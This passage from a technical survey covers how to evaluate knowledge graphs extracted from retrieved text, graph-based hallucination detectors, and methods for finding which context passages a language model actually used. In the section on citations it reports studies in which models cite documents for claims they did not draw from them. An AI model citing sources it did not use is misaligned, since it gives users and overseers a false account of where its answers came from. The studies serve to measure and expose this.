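A stricter benchmark, from September 2026, requires the model to use a fixed set of classes and relations and reproduce a reference graph, including the numerical values. Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials*, collected its 126 passages for research on materials that can withstand the conditions in a fusion reactor. The researchers made graphs by hand for the 15 passages that serve as examples for prompts. For the 111 test passages, a model drafted the reference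 graphs, and five domain experts and three researchers corrected them.

The score is an edit distance. It starts from the cost of the additions, deletions and substitutions that turn the extracted graph P into the expected graph E. It then divides this by the cost of deleting P completely and building E from an empty graph, ∅:

d(P, E) = cost(P → E) / [cost(P → ∅) + cost(∅ → E)]

A distance of 0 means that the extracted and expected graphs are identical, and 1 is the worst possible result. Sbodio and colleagues tried 168 combinations of six open models and various prompts. The best combination came within 0.1 of the expected graph for 45.9% of the passages. With a limit of 0.2, the best result was 67.6%. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best figures were 15.3% and 36.0%.

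These limits are more lenient than they look. A graph whose only fault is that it lacks a share m of the expected content has a distance of about m/(2 − m), so it can lack 18% of the content and still be within 0.1, or a third and still be within 0.2. Also, 14 of the 111 test passages contain nothing relevant, so their correct graph is empty. If the best combination got all 14 right, it came within 0.1 on only 37 of the other 97, or 38%.

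The low scores are probably due largely to the strict criterion, whereas MINE accepts any wording from which a judge can infer the fact. The six models are also older and weaker than the best models of 2026. Still, the benchmark results suggest that a high MINE score is not a good reason to trust a graph extracted from dense technical text.

### From single facts to a whole answer

A checker needs high recall on the facts that matter to the answer being checked. A graph that contains 14 of an article's 15 facts scores 93%, but the missing fact may be the exception that makes the answer wrong, like the one about drug B in the invented trial. It may also be a fact needed to support a correct answer.

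Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring this by testing 242 questions about Wikipedia articles, using graphs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted. A model given only the retrieved triples answered 61% of the questions correctly with KGGen's graphs and 71% with graphs from Chen and colleagues' own method. When the model also received the text that the triples came from, it answered 82% and 84% correctly. For many questions, then, the retrieved triples lacked something that the answer needed.

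The chance of a gap grows with the number of facts involved. Let r be the probability that the graph shows a given fact. If an answer depends on three facts and omissions are independent, then

P(the graph shows all three) = r³

At KGGen's original score of 66%, the graph would contain all three facts for about 29% of such answers (0.66³). The figure rises to 57% at a score of 83%, and to 89% at SocraticKG's best score of 96.3%, which would still leave a gap in about one answer in nine.

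Omissions are unlikely to be independent. An extractor that misses an entity also loses the facts about it, and it can lose several facts by mishandling one sentence. Such clustering makes the probability that all three facts appear higher than r³. That probability can be as high as r, if the three always appear or go missing together, and as low as 3r − 2 (or zero, where that is negative), if no two ever go missing together. At r = 0.66 the range is 0–66%, so r³ is only a rough guide. At r = 0.963 the range narrows to 89–96%.

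A bigger problem is that r averages over facts of different kinds. A hypothetical system might keep 95% of plain statements but only half of all exceptions. If an answer depends on two plain statements and one exception, the probability that the graph contains all three would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.45. If exceptions are rare, r will be close to 95%, and using it for all three facts would give 0.86. None of these studies reports recall separately for exceptions. The closest evidence is a test in which Abolhasani and colleagues turned off the extraction of qualifiers such as times and conditions. TRACE-KG's score fell from 91% to 82%, more than when they removed any other component.

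### Weaknesses of the measures

MINE can give credit for a fact that the graph does not state. In an example from Mo and colleagues, KGGen's graph passed a test for the fact that decentralization gives cryptocurrency users more control over their funds. The triples they list include (cryptocurrencies, are, decentralized) and (cryptocurrencies, provide control over, funds), but none makes decentralization the reason for the control. The judge had to infer that connection, which may be exactly what a user wants to check. Because the articles cover familiar subjects, a judge may also fill such gaps from its parametric knowledge, despite instructions to use only the graph.

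A fact can also fail the check even though the graph contains it, if the search for nearby nodes misses the right part of the graph.

A model also chooses the 15 facts tested for each article. Chen and colleagues count roughly 2,700 sentences in MINE, or 27 per article, so much of each article goes untested. Models may favor prominent, simply worded statements, which are the easiest to extract. If so, the scores overstate recall for side remarks and exceptions.

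MINE's articles, each written to order on one topic, contain little irrelevant material and are cleaner than most retrieved passages, which may begin in the middle of an argument, contain advertisements or contradict each other. Huang and colleagues have a model remove irrelevant material before extraction. Without this step, their combined score for precision and recall on REBEL-Sub fell from 0.58 to 0.45.

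Few researchers have tested whether a system produces the same graph twice. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 twice on one paper, and the average ratings differed by less than 0.05 points. Two graphs with similar average ratings can still omit different facts, so running the extraction again might add or drop an exception.

None of these measures involves a person looking at the graph. In MINE, the software is given the fact and uses it to find the relevant nodes, and the judge only has to confirm that the fact is there. A user checking an answer does not know which exception to look for, so a fact can count as recovered even if that user would never notice it among 148 triples.

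## Using graphs to detect unsupported claims automatically

A user who compares an answer with dozens of triples can easily miss the one that matters. Software can make the comparison instead and colour each claim green, orange or red, depending on how well the text supports it. Researchers usually call this hallucination detection, where a hallucination is any claim that the given text does not support. The reliability of the colours depends on the detector, and graph-based detectors have made many mistakes on standard tests.

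### Scoring an answer one triple at a time

Most of these systems use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates how likely a claim is to follow from a source text, contradict it or do neither. If the source is "Drug A reduced asthma attacks in adults", the claim "Some adults took drug A" should get a high probability of entailment, and "Drug A increased asthma attacks" a high probability of contradiction. "Drug A is cheap" should get a high probability of neither.

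Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEval*, combined such a model with triple extraction:

1. A language model (Claude 2 in their experiments) turns the answer into triples.
2. An entailment model compares each triple with the full source text and estimates the probability *p* that the text does not support it.
3. If *p* exceeds 0.5 for any triple, the software flags the answer and shows the triples responsible.

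This turns only the answer into a graph and leaves the source as text, so a supported claim cannot be flagged because a graph of the source omitted something.

The idea behind GraphEval, which later graph displays build on, is slightly older. *Zero-Shot Fact-Checking with Semantic Triples and Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes a system that compares triples from a claim with triples from the evidence. In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) also checked an answer's triples against text, two months before GraphEval. They compared ways of dividing up 2,100 responses from seven language models. Compared with checking whole responses, checking triples scored about 10 points higher and checking sentences about 5 points higher. A single error is easy to overlook among the accurate statements in a long answer.

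### Does splitting the answer improve detection?

Sansford and colleagues tested GraphEval on three collections of news summaries that people had checked against the original articles. The largest, SummEval, contains 1,600 summaries of 100 articles, written by 16 models. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. It is the average of the share of faulty summaries that the detector flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes.

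| Entailment model | SummEval, alone → with GraphEval | QAGS-C, alone → with GraphEval | QAGS-X, alone → with GraphEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0% → 71.5% | 63.5% → 72.2% | 75.5% → 75.2% |
| TRUE | 61.3% → 72.4% | 61.8% → 71.7% | 72.6% → 73.9% |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9% → 79.2% | 75.6% → 78.1% | 79.0% → 79.6% |

The average gain was 6.2 points. GraphEval made almost no difference on QAGS-X because the summaries there average only 18 words, which left little to split.

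Stronger checkers seem to gain nothing from splitting claims up first. In *GraphCheck*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran GraphEval on seven benchmarks, where its balanced accuracy averaged 65.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given each whole claim and the source, averaged 73.6%. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into simple facts left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) tested Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on short claims with the evidence supplied. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.2 when it checked each claim whole and 81.1 when it checked plain triples.

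One reason is that triples leave out details. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about France's population in 2026, "excluding overseas departments". A triple that contains only the number could pass when the year is wrong, or fail because the source gives a different total that includes those departments. Their system attaches such details as qualifiers and scored 85.9, almost as high as checking the whole claim. It also records whether the error is in the main triple or a qualifier, so a display could colour only the year red.

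Another reason is the rule that one bad triple condemns the whole answer. If the detector wrongly flags each supported triple with probability *a*, and these errors are independent, then for a sound answer with *n* triples

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported triples, its errors are independent, and one flagged triple is enough to flag the whole answer, then a fully supported answer of ten triples has a 40% chance of a false alarm. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) defends a similar rule on the ground that one false statement can invalidate a document. That is reasonable for an audit, but users who often see false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

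The benefit of splitting a claim also depends on finding the right evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on one collection when each part came with its own evidence. Giving every part the same evidence for the whole claim brought almost no gain there, and on another collection, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by about 7 points.

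### Turning both sides into triples

Agrawal (2025), in *Graphing the Truth*, extended GraphEval by extracting triples from the source as well. For each triple in the answer, the new version, GraphEval+, finds the source triples closest in meaning, and the entailment model sees only those. This was meant to help because entailment models handle long texts poorly. Agrawal also tried a simpler method, SICI, which checks whole sentences after replacing pronouns with the names they stand for. The results are for the 1,600 SummEval summaries:

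| Method | What the entailment model checks | Balanced accuracy | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM alone | The whole summary | 66% | Not given |
| GraphEval | Triples from the summary, against the article | 71.5% | Not given |
| GraphEval+ | Triples from the summary, against triples from the article | 53% | About 8 hours |
| SICI-0 | Single sentences | 67% | About 30 minutes |
| SICI-1 | Sentences with one neighbour on each side | 70% | About 30 minutes |

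Agrawal took the first two figures from the GraphEval paper, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Even so, GraphEval+ did barely better than guessing, and checking whole sentences instead of triples came within two points of GraphEval.

Agrawal's likely explanation for the 53% is that GraphEval+ counted every failed extraction as a hallucination. This can be only part of the story unless failures were very common. Suppose that extraction failed for a share *f* of the summaries, sound and faulty alike, and that GraphEval+ otherwise performed as well as GraphEval. Flagging every failure is no better than guessing, so the balanced accuracy in per cent would be

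(1 − f) × 71.5 + f × 50

For this to equal 53, *f* would have to be about 0.86. If failures were rarer than that, something else must have lowered the score. Omissions are an obvious candidate, because a correct claim in the summary has nothing to match if the article's triples lack that fact. Agrawal did not test the two explanations separately.

Extracting triples from both the answer and the retrieved text has worked better on legal documents. For *HalluGraph*, Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,100 questions about leases and court opinions and made false versions of the correct answers, for example by replacing one company's name with another's. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a false one. HalluGraph's AUC was 0.94 on leases and 0.84 on court opinions, compared with 0.92 and 0.69 for an entailment model that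 read the text directly.

Most of HalluGraph's success came from matching names. It combines the share of the answer's entities that appear in the source or the question with the share of its relations that do. Entities alone gave an AUC of 0.87, and software can look up a name in a document without building a graph. Relations matter for errors such as swapping landlord and tenant, where every name is still in the source, but alone they gave an AUC of only 0.65. Combining the two gave 0.89. On short texts, more than 70% of the cases produced empty or nearly empty graphs, and the AUC fell to 0.42, below chance. In leases with convoluted clauses, the extractor missed some entities, which lowered the scores of correct answers.

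Noël and colleagues call an answer "provably grounded" if its entire graph occurs within the source graph. The term is too strong, because the source graph may omit an exception stated in the source text. In the invented trial, an answer that wrongly recommended drug A to patients taking drug B could get a perfect score, because (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks) would occur in both graphs.

### Comparing whole graphs

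Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, give the graph a single score instead of checking each triple separately. A language model extracts triples from the summary and the article in one prompt, so that it can use the same names in both. For each summary triple, the software keeps the most similar article triple, and it gives labels with similar meanings a common label. It then compares the two graphs with a graph kernel, a function that measures how alike two graphs are. This one combines each node's label with those of its neighbours, repeats the step five times, and compares how often each label σ occurs in the two graphs:

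k(G, G′) = Σ c(G, σ) · c(G′, σ)

Here c(G, σ) is the number of times σ occurs in graph G over all rounds. The software scales the result to a score between 0 and 1 and flags the summary if the score is below a cut-off.

KEA Explain had a balanced accuracy of 76.1% on SummEval and 71.1% on QAGS-C. These figures are hard to compare with GraphEval's because Haskins and Adams used a more lenient definition of a sound summary and chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same datasets they used for testing. The best cut-off was 0.15 for SummEval and 0.5 for QAGS-C, even though both contain summaries of articles from the same news sources. A developer would therefore need checked answers from the intended application to choose a suitable cut-off.

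The system's main advantage is its contrastive explanations, which users can check quickly because they give the specific information in the source that conflicts with the faulty claim. The software looks for pairs of triples that differ in only one element, such as (France, capital city, Paris) and (France, capital, Rome), and a language model describes the difference. For example, one summary in SummEval states that the cricketer Ben Stokes broke his neck, and the explanation gives the correct injury, a wrist broken when he punched a locker.

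Haskins and Adams rated 20 explanations on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.85 for summaries with the worst errors and 3.15 for those with the mildest, because subtle errors seldom produce two triples that clearly conflict. Users are more likely to notice an error about a broken neck on their own than a missing condition, so the explanations are weakest for the errors that users are most likely to miss.

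### Finding the faulty words

To highlight errors in an answer, software has to match each unsupported triple to particular words. The SemEval-2025 contest on hallucinations tested this by asking 43 teams to mark the exact characters that were wrong in answers in 14 languages. The score is the number of characters marked by both the software and the human annotators, divided by the number marked by either.

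*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He et al., 2025), by the team that ranked first on average, compares three approaches that use text from a web search. When GPT-4o-mini read the text and copied out the unsupported parts of the English test answers, the overlap was 0.55–0.56. When a stronger model, o1, corrected the answers with as few changes as possible, the overlap was 0.53. The third approach turned the search results into a graph, checked each fact in the answer against it, and asked a model which words expressed the false facts. Its overlap was only 0.20–0.22, at most half the 0.44 that GPT-4o-mini achieved without retrieved text.

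Yet Huang, He and colleagues found on inspection that the graph-based check identified false facts reasonably well. The last step, matching those facts to words in the answer, failed. Such failures greatly lower the score. If an answer reads "The capital of France is Berlin" and the software marks the whole sentence instead of "Berlin", only six of the 31 marked characters are right, for a score of 0.19. A user might still find that mark helpful, but marking the wrong sentence would be worse than marking nothing.

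Developers can avoid this step by recording where each claim came from when they extract it. Oukelmoun and colleagues have the model copy short claims word for word from the answer, so a plain text search can find them there.

### What the colours mean

In Agrawal's display, each claim from the answer is a node in a chart. Nodes further to the right have higher entailment scores, and nodes higher up are more similar to the source. Lines connect each node to the closest source claims. Green nodes are rated reliable, orange ones suspicious and red ones probable hallucinations. The chart also has four named regions, such as "Plausible But Unsupported". The combined confidence score is three quarters entailment and one quarter similarity. Similarity is a doubtful guide to support, since "drug A reduced attacks" and "drug A did not reduce attacks" are very similar. In Noël and colleagues' legal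 tests, one similarity measure had an AUC of only 0.54–0.60.

The lines let a user compare a doubtful claim with the nearest source claims. Agrawal mentions favourable early feedback from reviewers but reports no experiment with users, so it is unknown whether the display helps people reject wrong answers or reduces their mental effort, as Agrawal suggests.

Similar colours can also mean different things. *ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against Wikidata and marks them red if Wikidata contradicts them and amber if Wikidata cannot settle them. In its test data, 1,068 of 1,677 claims were in the amber group. A user who read amber as "probably false" would distrust most of the text because of gaps in Wikidata.

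Even a clearly defined red mark is hard to interpret without knowing how common errors are. Let *s* be the share of faulty answers that a detector flags, *t* the share of sound answers that it passes, and π the share of all answers that are faulty. Then

P(faulty | red) = sπ / [sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π)]

On SummEval, KEA Explain flagged 73.6% of the faulty summaries, and its balanced accuracy implies that it passed 78.6% of the sound ones. Only 27.6% of its flags were correct. Together, these figures imply that about one summary in ten was faulty. If half had been faulty, 77% of the flags would have been correct, but the share of passed summaries (those marked green) that were sound would have fallen from 96% to 75%. A designer who knows the approximate error rate could print the corresponding percentages next to the colours.

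Even a correct green mark is evidence only of support, not of use, because the detectors compare finished texts.

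## Finding out which parts of the context the model used

It matters whether the model used the retrieved passages, even when the user has confirmed that they support the answer. A model that answered from parametric knowledge may do the same on another question whose passages contain newer facts that contradict its training.

### Why the graph alone cannot show use

The argument that an extracted graph cannot show use has three premises:

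1. The graph depends only on the passages and the extractor. If P stands for the passages and E for the extractor, the graph is E(P).
2. Whether a model used a passage depends on how its answer would respond to a change in that passage.
3. A model that follows the passages and a model that ignores them can give the same answer to the same question.

Both models receive the same passages, so the user sees the same graph, E(P), next to both answers and cannot tell from it which model is answering.

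In the Paris example from Pham and colleagues, both models answer "euro". A researcher can tell them apart by replacing "euro" with "French franc" in the context. The model that follows the passages then answers "French franc", while the one that ignores them still answers "euro". The graph also changes, but in the same way for both models.

Giving the extractor the answer along with the passages would not help, because the two models gave the same answer. Outside knowledge sometimes helps. If the only passage is a confidential memo from yesterday and the answer repeats a figure from it, the model almost certainly got the figure from the memo. But this conclusion depends on what the model could have known beforehand, and a user could reach it from the memo without a graph.

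### Citations added after the answer

Many systems cite passages in their answers. A designer might highlight the relations that come from the cited passages and label them as the ones the model used, but the label would be only as reliable as the citations.

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. The phrase added no facts about penguins, so a model that cites only what it used should not cite the document for it. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

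Khan and Bhuyan give an example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then appended four words of this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

They also added a control that the earlier study lacked. A model might cite the altered document anyway, so they subtract the rate at which it does so without the planted words:

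effect = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted)

For documents that the model had already cited for something else, the second rate is 100%, because the researchers selected them for having a citation. In their own tests, the model cited 79–90% of these documents after the planting. The planting had thus lowered the rate, although 79–90% on its own looks like strong evidence of unfaithful citation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the effect was 11–20 percentage points. A raw figure such as the 55% for Command R+ is therefore hard to interpret.

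The control matters less for relevant documents that the model had not cited, where the second rate is zero. Planting the words in these documents led the model to cite them for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 2.9% on one based on web pages. These rates may miss some unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory and then finds the right passage to cite would pass the test.

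Rewarding a model for correct final answers did not fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained this way from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, 12.8–14.7% of the agents' citations pointed to the planted words, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The study could only detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

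In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss investigated what makes another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, cite a document. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones restored or removed the citation. An important activation was at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but this activation differs depending on whether the document also mentions Uganda. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

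Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation can come from a name-matching process that runs in parallel with answering. This would explain why a few planted words can change a citation without changing the answer. However, their documents were single sentences built from a template, and larger models may cite differently.

### Removing sentences and running the model again

Interventions avoid relying on the model's own account of its sources. Let M(q, C) be the answer to question q with context C. The effect of a part i of the context is

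effect(i) = d( M(q, C), M(q, C without i) )

where d measures how different the two answers are. It can be a simple check for a changed answer, a measure of similarity in meaning, or the fall in the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. Probabilities reveal smaller effects. If removing a sentence lowers an answer's probability from 95% to 60%, the model will usually still give that answer, but the sentence clearly mattered.

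Testing each sentence separately takes one run per sentence, which is slow for long contexts. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at a time instead:

1. Software splits the context into sentences.
2. It removes each sentence with probability ½ and records the probability *p* that the model gives to its original answer.
3. It repeats this with new random selections, 32 times in the cheapest version.
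4. It fits a linear model that predicts *p* from the sentences that were present:

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was not, and the weight w_i is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits this problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences in one of their examples.

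In another example, Llama-3-70B had to name an artist who worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It answered Steven Wilson, with the album *Grace for Drowning*. The sentence with the album's release date scored 7.96, the one about Wilson's work with King Crimson scored 5.17, and the one that identifies the album as his scored 4.88. According to the linear model, removing the release-date sentence would divide the odds of the answer by nearly 3,000 (e^7.96). A sentence about the album's Grammy nomination scored 2.93, so it evidently affected the answer too, although it has no bearing on the question.

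Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four other methods of choosing important sentences, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Removing ContextCite's top sentences lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by the other methods. One of the other methods adds up the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it processes text. This method did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but much worse for Phi-3-mini, so attention weights are not a reliable way to find the important sentences.

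The scores can also help check whether the context supports an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sentences and asked it whether its answer followed from them. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than when it had the whole context. If a model misreads a sentence, a search for text that supports its answer may find nothing, but ContextCite can find the misread sentence.

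ContextCite can miss indirect use of the context. Suppose a model takes a birth year from the context and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on the birth year. But ContextCite keeps the first sentence in place when it tests the second, so the model can still work out the age without the source, and the source may get a low score.

### Removing nodes and relations

In some GraphRAG systems, researchers have tested parts of the graph instead of sentences. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract a graph of 53,411 entities from medical articles. For each question, it finds the shortest path between the entities in the question and turns this path into text for the model. The researchers then remove a node, a relation or a whole triple from the path and check whether the model chooses a different answer.

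One of their questions concerns a baby whose missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid, which left the lungs underdeveloped. The model must decide whether doctors would call this an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The path links the lung condition to the lack of fluid through a third condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn.

| What the researchers removed | The model's answer |
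|---|---|
| Nothing | An association |
| The node for pulmonary hypertension | A sequence |
| The relation between pulmonary hypertension and lack of fluid | A sequence |
| The triple that contains this relation | An association |

The system then tells the user that pulmonary hypertension is "the most important condition for answering the question". But the correct answer is "a sequence", since doctors call this chain of defects the Potter sequence. The model answered incorrectly with the full path and correctly without the node. The node affected the answer, but apparently by misleading the model, and a user could easily take the explanation as a reason to trust the wrong answer.

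The last row is also odd, because the original answer came back when the whole triple was removed, which takes away more than removing only its relation. Incomplete paths produce strange text, such as a relation with no subject, and the model may be reacting to that. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on a particular fact.

Balanos and colleagues tested the method on 128 questions from medical entrance exams. Removing triples had the greatest impact on the answer in 57 cases, removing nodes in 41 and removing relations in 30. On 37 questions from a second benchmark, the counts were 23, six and eight. It is unsurprising that triples had the greatest impact most often, since removing one usually takes out the most text. The method also needed fewer model calls than RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes a few words at a time. It made about 20 calls per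 question, while RAG-Ex made over 60.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, measure changes in free-text answers. If a₀ is the original answer and a_p is the answer after removing part p of the graph, the importance of p is

Imp(p) = 1 − sim(a₀, a_p)

where sim is the similarity in meaning. The system then divides every score by the highest one for that question, so the most important part always scores 1. This makes the scores easy to display but hides how large the effects were. If the model ignored the graph and its answers varied only slightly in wording, the raw scores might be 0.02 and 0.01. The user would see 1 and 0.5.

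Li and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.62 for removing nodes, compared with 0.54 for RAG-Ex. They had no record of what the models had used, so they counted a node or relation as important if it was similar in meaning to the answer. For the answer "They set off to wash clothes", a node called "Clothes" would count as important even if the model already knew the story. One of their test stories was *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, which a language model has probably seen many times in training. If the model answered from memory, removing a node would correctly have no effect, but the benchmark would count this as a mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may bias the evaluation.

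### When the graph is only on the screen

KGRAG-Ex and XGRAG can test relations directly because the graph facts are part of the model's input. A graph of the passages is not part of the input, so if a user deletes an arrow from the diagram and asks the question again, the model receives exactly the same text as before. Any change in the answer is random variation, and an unchanged answer doesn't show that the relation was unimportant.

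To test an arrow in such a graph, software has to work on the text behind it:

1. Follow the provenance links from the arrow to every sentence that states the relation.
2. Remove those sentences from the passages, or replace the fact in them with a different one.
3. Run the model again with the same question and settings.
4. Compare the new answer with the original.
5. Repeat the run with the original passages, to see how much the answer varies by chance.

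The result applies to whole sentences, not to the arrow alone. In the invented trial, both (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks) and (drug A, tested in, adults) come from a single sentence, which also contains the exception for patients taking drug B. Removing that sentence deletes all three facts, so both arrows get the same score. Rewriting only the words "reduced asthma attacks" would be more precise.

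Removing part of the context can also change the meaning of the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The order of the passages can affect the answer too. In *RAGE Against the Machine*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 to choose the best of three tennis players from several documents with different rankings. It chose Roger Federer, but when they moved the first document to second place, it chose Novak Djokovic. Removing a passage moves all the later ones forward, so part of the effect may come from their new positions. Replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length would keep them in place.

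Software could run ContextCite on all the sentences, rather than testing only the arrows, and give each arrow the scores of the sentences it came from. This would also cover sentences that the extractor skipped. If a sentence with a high score has no arrow, the interface could list it separately to show the user that the model relied on something missing from the graph.

### When two passages contain the same fact

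Suppose a user asks what size drug A's tablets are, and two passages give the size as 20 mg. The drug is invented, so the model cannot have learned the answer in training.

| Passages in the context | Answer |
|---|---|
| Both | 20 mg |
| Only passage 1 | 20 mg |
| Only passage 2 | 20 mg |
| Neither | The passages do not give the size |

Removing either passage alone does not change the answer, so both score zero, and a user might conclude that the model ignored them. Removing both does change the answer, so the model must have used at least one, but the experiment does not show which.

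This situation is common. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. It scores documents with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A document's score is the amount it adds when the documents are added one by one, averaged over all possible orders. In the tablet example, whichever passage comes first adds the answer and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem among AI agents. If three agents each give the same perfect answer, removing any one of them has no effect, while Shapley values divide the credit equally.

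ContextCite's random removals are a partial remedy. With *k* copies of a fact, removing one copy matters only in runs where all the others are missing too. Each of these is missing with probability ½, so the average effect of a copy is

(½)^(k−1)

The next table compares the methods, scoring 1 if the answer appears and 0 if it does not. ContextCite uses log odds, so its actual scores would be on a different scale.

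| Method | Score per copy, two copies | Score per copy, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one copy | 0 | 0 |
| Average over random removals | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/5 |

Removing all the copies together has an effect of 1 in both cases. With five copies, random removal eliminates all of them in only one run out of 32 on average, so a 32-run version of ContextCite may never run the model without the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest setting aside a few runs to check its predictions. Even with two copies, the best linear fit predicts 1.25 instead of 1 when both are present, and 0.25 instead of 0 when neither is.

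RAGE searches for joint effects directly. It removes single documents first, then pairs, then larger groups, until the answer changes or it reaches a limit on the number of runs. It can also start from an empty context and look for the smallest set of documents that produces the answer. With ten documents, there are ten single removals and 45 pairs, but 1,024 combinations in all, so an exhaustive search soon requires a lot of computation.

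An extracted graph could shorten this search. If two passages state the same relation and the software keeps both provenance links when it merges the triples, the arrow leads to both sentences. The software can then remove them together in one run. This works only if the extractor found both statements and recognized them as equivalent. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with their graphs, in which one object could appear as "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch". On the Goldilocks story, their method's F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.41 when they did not merge such duplicates before testing. One likely reason is that removing one node left much of the same information in another.

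Deleting text from the context does not remove a model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training. If software deletes every sentence about France's currency, most models will still answer "euro". This shows that the model did not need the passages, but it may still have used them when they were present. Replacing "euro" with "French franc" is a better test, because the text and the model's memory then lead to different answers.

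### Relevant facts that do not add up to an answer

Pham and colleagues applied such replacements on a large scale in GRACE, a benchmark for GraphRAG. They took questions with known answers in Wikidata and made five versions of the graph facts for each. The first is intact, the second lacks a link that the answer depends on, the third contains tempting alternatives, such as France's former currency, the fourth contains additional entities with many connections, and the fifth replaces the answer with a different entity. Every version has the same question and the same four answer options, one of which is that the information is insufficient. Of 6,046 candidate questions, 4,028 passed all the checks.

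With retrieval always on, a standard system answered 60.9% of the questions correctly when the graph was intact. After the swap, it chose the replacement, now the correct option, for only 42.4%. The system therefore followed the graph less often when the graph contradicted what the model had probably learned in training. Testing only intact graphs would not reveal this difference.

Pham and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate how relevant each fact is to the question. They gave these estimates to the answering model, Qwen3.5-35B, along with the complete graph. A second version also checks whether the graph as a whole is sufficient, and chooses "insufficient information" if it is not.

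| Version of the graph | Graph alone | With relevance estimates | With relevance estimates and sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.8% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Necessary link removed | 55.4% | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| Tempting alternatives added | 62.1% | 66.6% | 60.1% |

The relevance estimates helped whenever the graph still contained the answer, including after a swap, when accuracy rose by 7.6 points. But they lowered accuracy by eight points when a necessary link was missing. The remaining facts were about the right entities, and emphasizing them apparently led the model to answer when it should have declined. In the currency example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France is highly relevant, but it does not establish which currency France uses.

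Joren and colleagues' example of Bob's birthplace has the same gap. A display that highlights the most relevant nodes could mislead people in a similar way, although Pham and colleagues tested only models.

The sufficiency check more than made up for the loss, but part of its success may come from learning to recognize the words "Unknown entity", which appear in about 99% of the graphs with a missing link. It was also too cautious when graphs contained plausible alternatives, and rejected some that did support an answer. Another retrieval system in the study was even more cautious, and was right in 69.9% of cases with a missing link but only 31.3% with an intact graph. A high score on incomplete graphs can therefore simply mean that a system often declines to answer.

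### Graphs of the model's internal computation

Like a knowledge graph, an attribution graph has nodes and arrows, but they represent how information moves through a model while it produces an answer. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such graphs for Llama-3-8B in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*.

| | Graph extracted from the passages | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| A node is | An entity, such as France | The model's internal state at one word or word fragment in one layer |
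| An arrow is | A relation stated in the text, such as "currency" | An estimate of how much one internal state contributed to another |
| If another model gives the same answer | The graph stays the same | The graph can change |
| A user can compare an arrow with | A sentence | Nothing in the text |

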